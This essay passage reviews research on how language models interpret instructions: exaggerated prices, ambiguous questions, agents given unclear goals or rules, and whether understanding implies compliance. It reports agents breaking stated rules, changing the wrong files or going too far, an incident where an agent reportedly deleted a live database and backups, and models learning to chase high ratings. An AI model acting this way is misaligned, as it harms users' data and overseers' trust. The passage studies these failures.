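When a speaker exaggerates, people often treat the words as evidence of what the speaker means. If Bob says that his new kettle cost $10,000, his friends conclude that he found it expensive, not that he paid that much. Suppose that one kettle in a million costs $10,000, and that one in a thousand buyers of ordinary kettles would complain by claiming to have paid that price. Even if everyone who paid $10,000 said so, exaggeration would be about a thousand times as likely as the literal reading. People also interpret round numbers less exactly, so "$50" suggests about $50, while "$48" suggests exactly $48.

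Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, asked three models how likely various prices were after someone named a price for a kettle, a watch or a laptop. They compared the models' answers with people's answers from a 2014 study. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the researchers compared with people's answers | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
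|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation, asked directly | 0.41 | 0.528 | 0.365 |
| Interpretation, after an example of reasoning about the speaker's aims and usual prices | 0.579 | 0.558 | 0.603 |
| Interpretation, after an example of reasoning about usual prices only | 0.70 | 0.596 | 0.774 |
| Knowledge of usual prices | 0.889 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The language models tended to interpret the numbers too literally, and they interpreted round numbers more exactly than precise ones, which is the opposite of what people do. But their estimates of what things usually cost were good. The researchers put each language model's estimates of prices, and of how expensive people would find them, into a mathematical model of how listeners reason about a speaker's aims. The mathematical model's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.9 with people's answers, but at most 0.635 with the language models' own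 direct answers.

The models therefore had much of the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it, as in the tests where models defined concepts correctly but misused them. Showing them an example of the right reasoning helped, so part of the problem was that they didn't reason this way on their own. However, the test covered only three household purchases, and all three models are now old.

### How models handle unclear instructions

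A model may recognise that a question is ambiguous but not ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on a sample of 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a character in several films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified the ambiguous ones fairly well, often 60% to 80% of the time. But even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions when given the questions themselves.

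These figures probably overstate the gap. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity was just a tendency to say "ambiguous". The task was also to answer the questions, which may have discouraged the models from asking anything. The models were not new, and the most recent came from the GPT-4.1 family.

Newer tests give agents tasks instead of questions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks by removing or blurring one kind of information at a time: the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the rules about what the agent may do. It combined five models with four harnesses (the programs that run a model and connect it to its tools), for 20,160 runs in total. The table shows how often the agents finished the task, how often they kept to the rules, and how often they did both, as percentages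 of runs.

| Instruction | Finished | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Rules missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

In the last row, Huang and colleagues scored the agents on rules they had removed from the instructions, so that row doesn't show that agents disobey rules they are given. The scores for unclear goals are also harsh, because nobody replied when an agent stopped to ask, and the run then usually counted as unfinished. The result for ambiguous rules is more informative, because the agents had some indication of what they were not allowed to do and still broke the rules in more than half of the runs.

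How often the agents asked for clarification depended partly on the harness. With the same models and unclear instructions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every request had received a complete answer, the share of fully successful runs would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When the rules were missing, they estimated a rise from 0 to only 3.2%, because the agents seldom asked in those runs.

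Ji and colleagues studied tasks much like the log-file example, including many deletions. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks. Some versions referred to the target only as "the old one" or similar. In the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary between 55.8% and 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Signs that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible did little to make the agents hold back, even though asking is most useful then. Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent meant to be working on a test system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

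Telling models to ask more isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that when prompts encouraged models to ask, they either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. The researchers instead propose training models with a reward based on how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(right answer | query and reply) − log P(right answer | query)

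If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is 2 bits (using logarithms to base 2). A reply that leaves the probability unchanged has a gain of zero, so the model learns to ask questions whose replies make the right answer more likely. It learns when to ask from a separate reward.

### Understanding and compliance

An AI system could understand an instruction and not follow it, just as a burglar can understand a "Keep out" sign and climb over the fence anyway.

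A machine clever enough to be dangerous would probably know that "make people happy" doesn't mean "keep everyone permanently drugged", as some people have argued. But it would act on this knowledge only if it already had the aim of doing what people mean, and intelligence doesn't supply that aim. Adding "and do what I mean" to the instruction doesn't help by itself, because the machine could understand those words and disregard them too. Developers also can't leave the problem for the finished machine to solve, because the machine will try to solve it only if they have already given it the right aim.

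In one version of this argument, programmers would have to write the aim in code, so they would first need an exact theory of meaning. Developers now train a model on text before they train it to follow instructions, so the later training can use what the model has already learned about meaning. This makes the task easier, but the later training usually rewards responses that people or other programs rate highly. A model could therefore learn to aim for high ratings, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's dialogue aimed for the programmer's satisfaction. Su and Cardie suspect that a milder version of this has already happened, and that models don't point out ambiguity because training rewards answers that seem helpful.

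It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system misunderstood an instruction or understood it and didn't comply. Suppose a developer finds in testing that a new model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. That finding fits both a model that misjudged its limits and one that knew them and exceeded them.

The two faults need different remedies, since clearer instructions help only with misunderstanding. To find out which fault a model has, researchers could ask it in a separate conversation whether the action was allowed. A correct answer would show that the model could work this out, but not that it had done so when it acted. They would also have to look for signs of that knowledge in its activations at the time, and test whether altering those activations changed what it did.

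### What the four views imply for instructions

If grasping a concept requires conscious acquaintance, an agent without experience may not grasp what its instructions are about. It could still follow many of them, much as a colour-blind person could fetch a red shirt by reading the label. The view has little bearing on instructions about log files, but it matters more for one like "make the medicine taste less bitter", where the agent would have to rely entirely on what people report.

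If understanding consists of correct use and internal structure, we should test whether an agent can apply an instruction like "delete old log files" in unfamiliar cases before we let it work on a real disk. A correct explanation of what "old log files" means would be weak evidence on its own, because models have often misused concepts they could define. We would have stronger evidence if we found that the mechanism behind the explanation also controls which files the agent deletes.

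If words get their reference from the community that uses them, an agent can have a mistaken idea of what "log file" means and still be talking about log files. That fits the design that treats goals as hypotheses, provided the agent defers to the right people when they correct it. But the community's meaning isn't always what the speaker has in mind. In English, "$10,000" means $10,000 even when Bob uses it to complain that a kettle was expensive. An agent can't work out which files this user wants to delete from the shared meaning of "old" alone.

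If people also have only descriptions and hypotheses, an agent that guesses at the user's meaning is doing what a human assistant would do, and lacking a direct grasp of concepts is no special obstacle. However, the user's own description may not settle every case. She may never have considered whether a week-old file from a retired application counts as old. When the agent asks, she may have to decide on the spot, and until she does, there is no right answer for it to guess.
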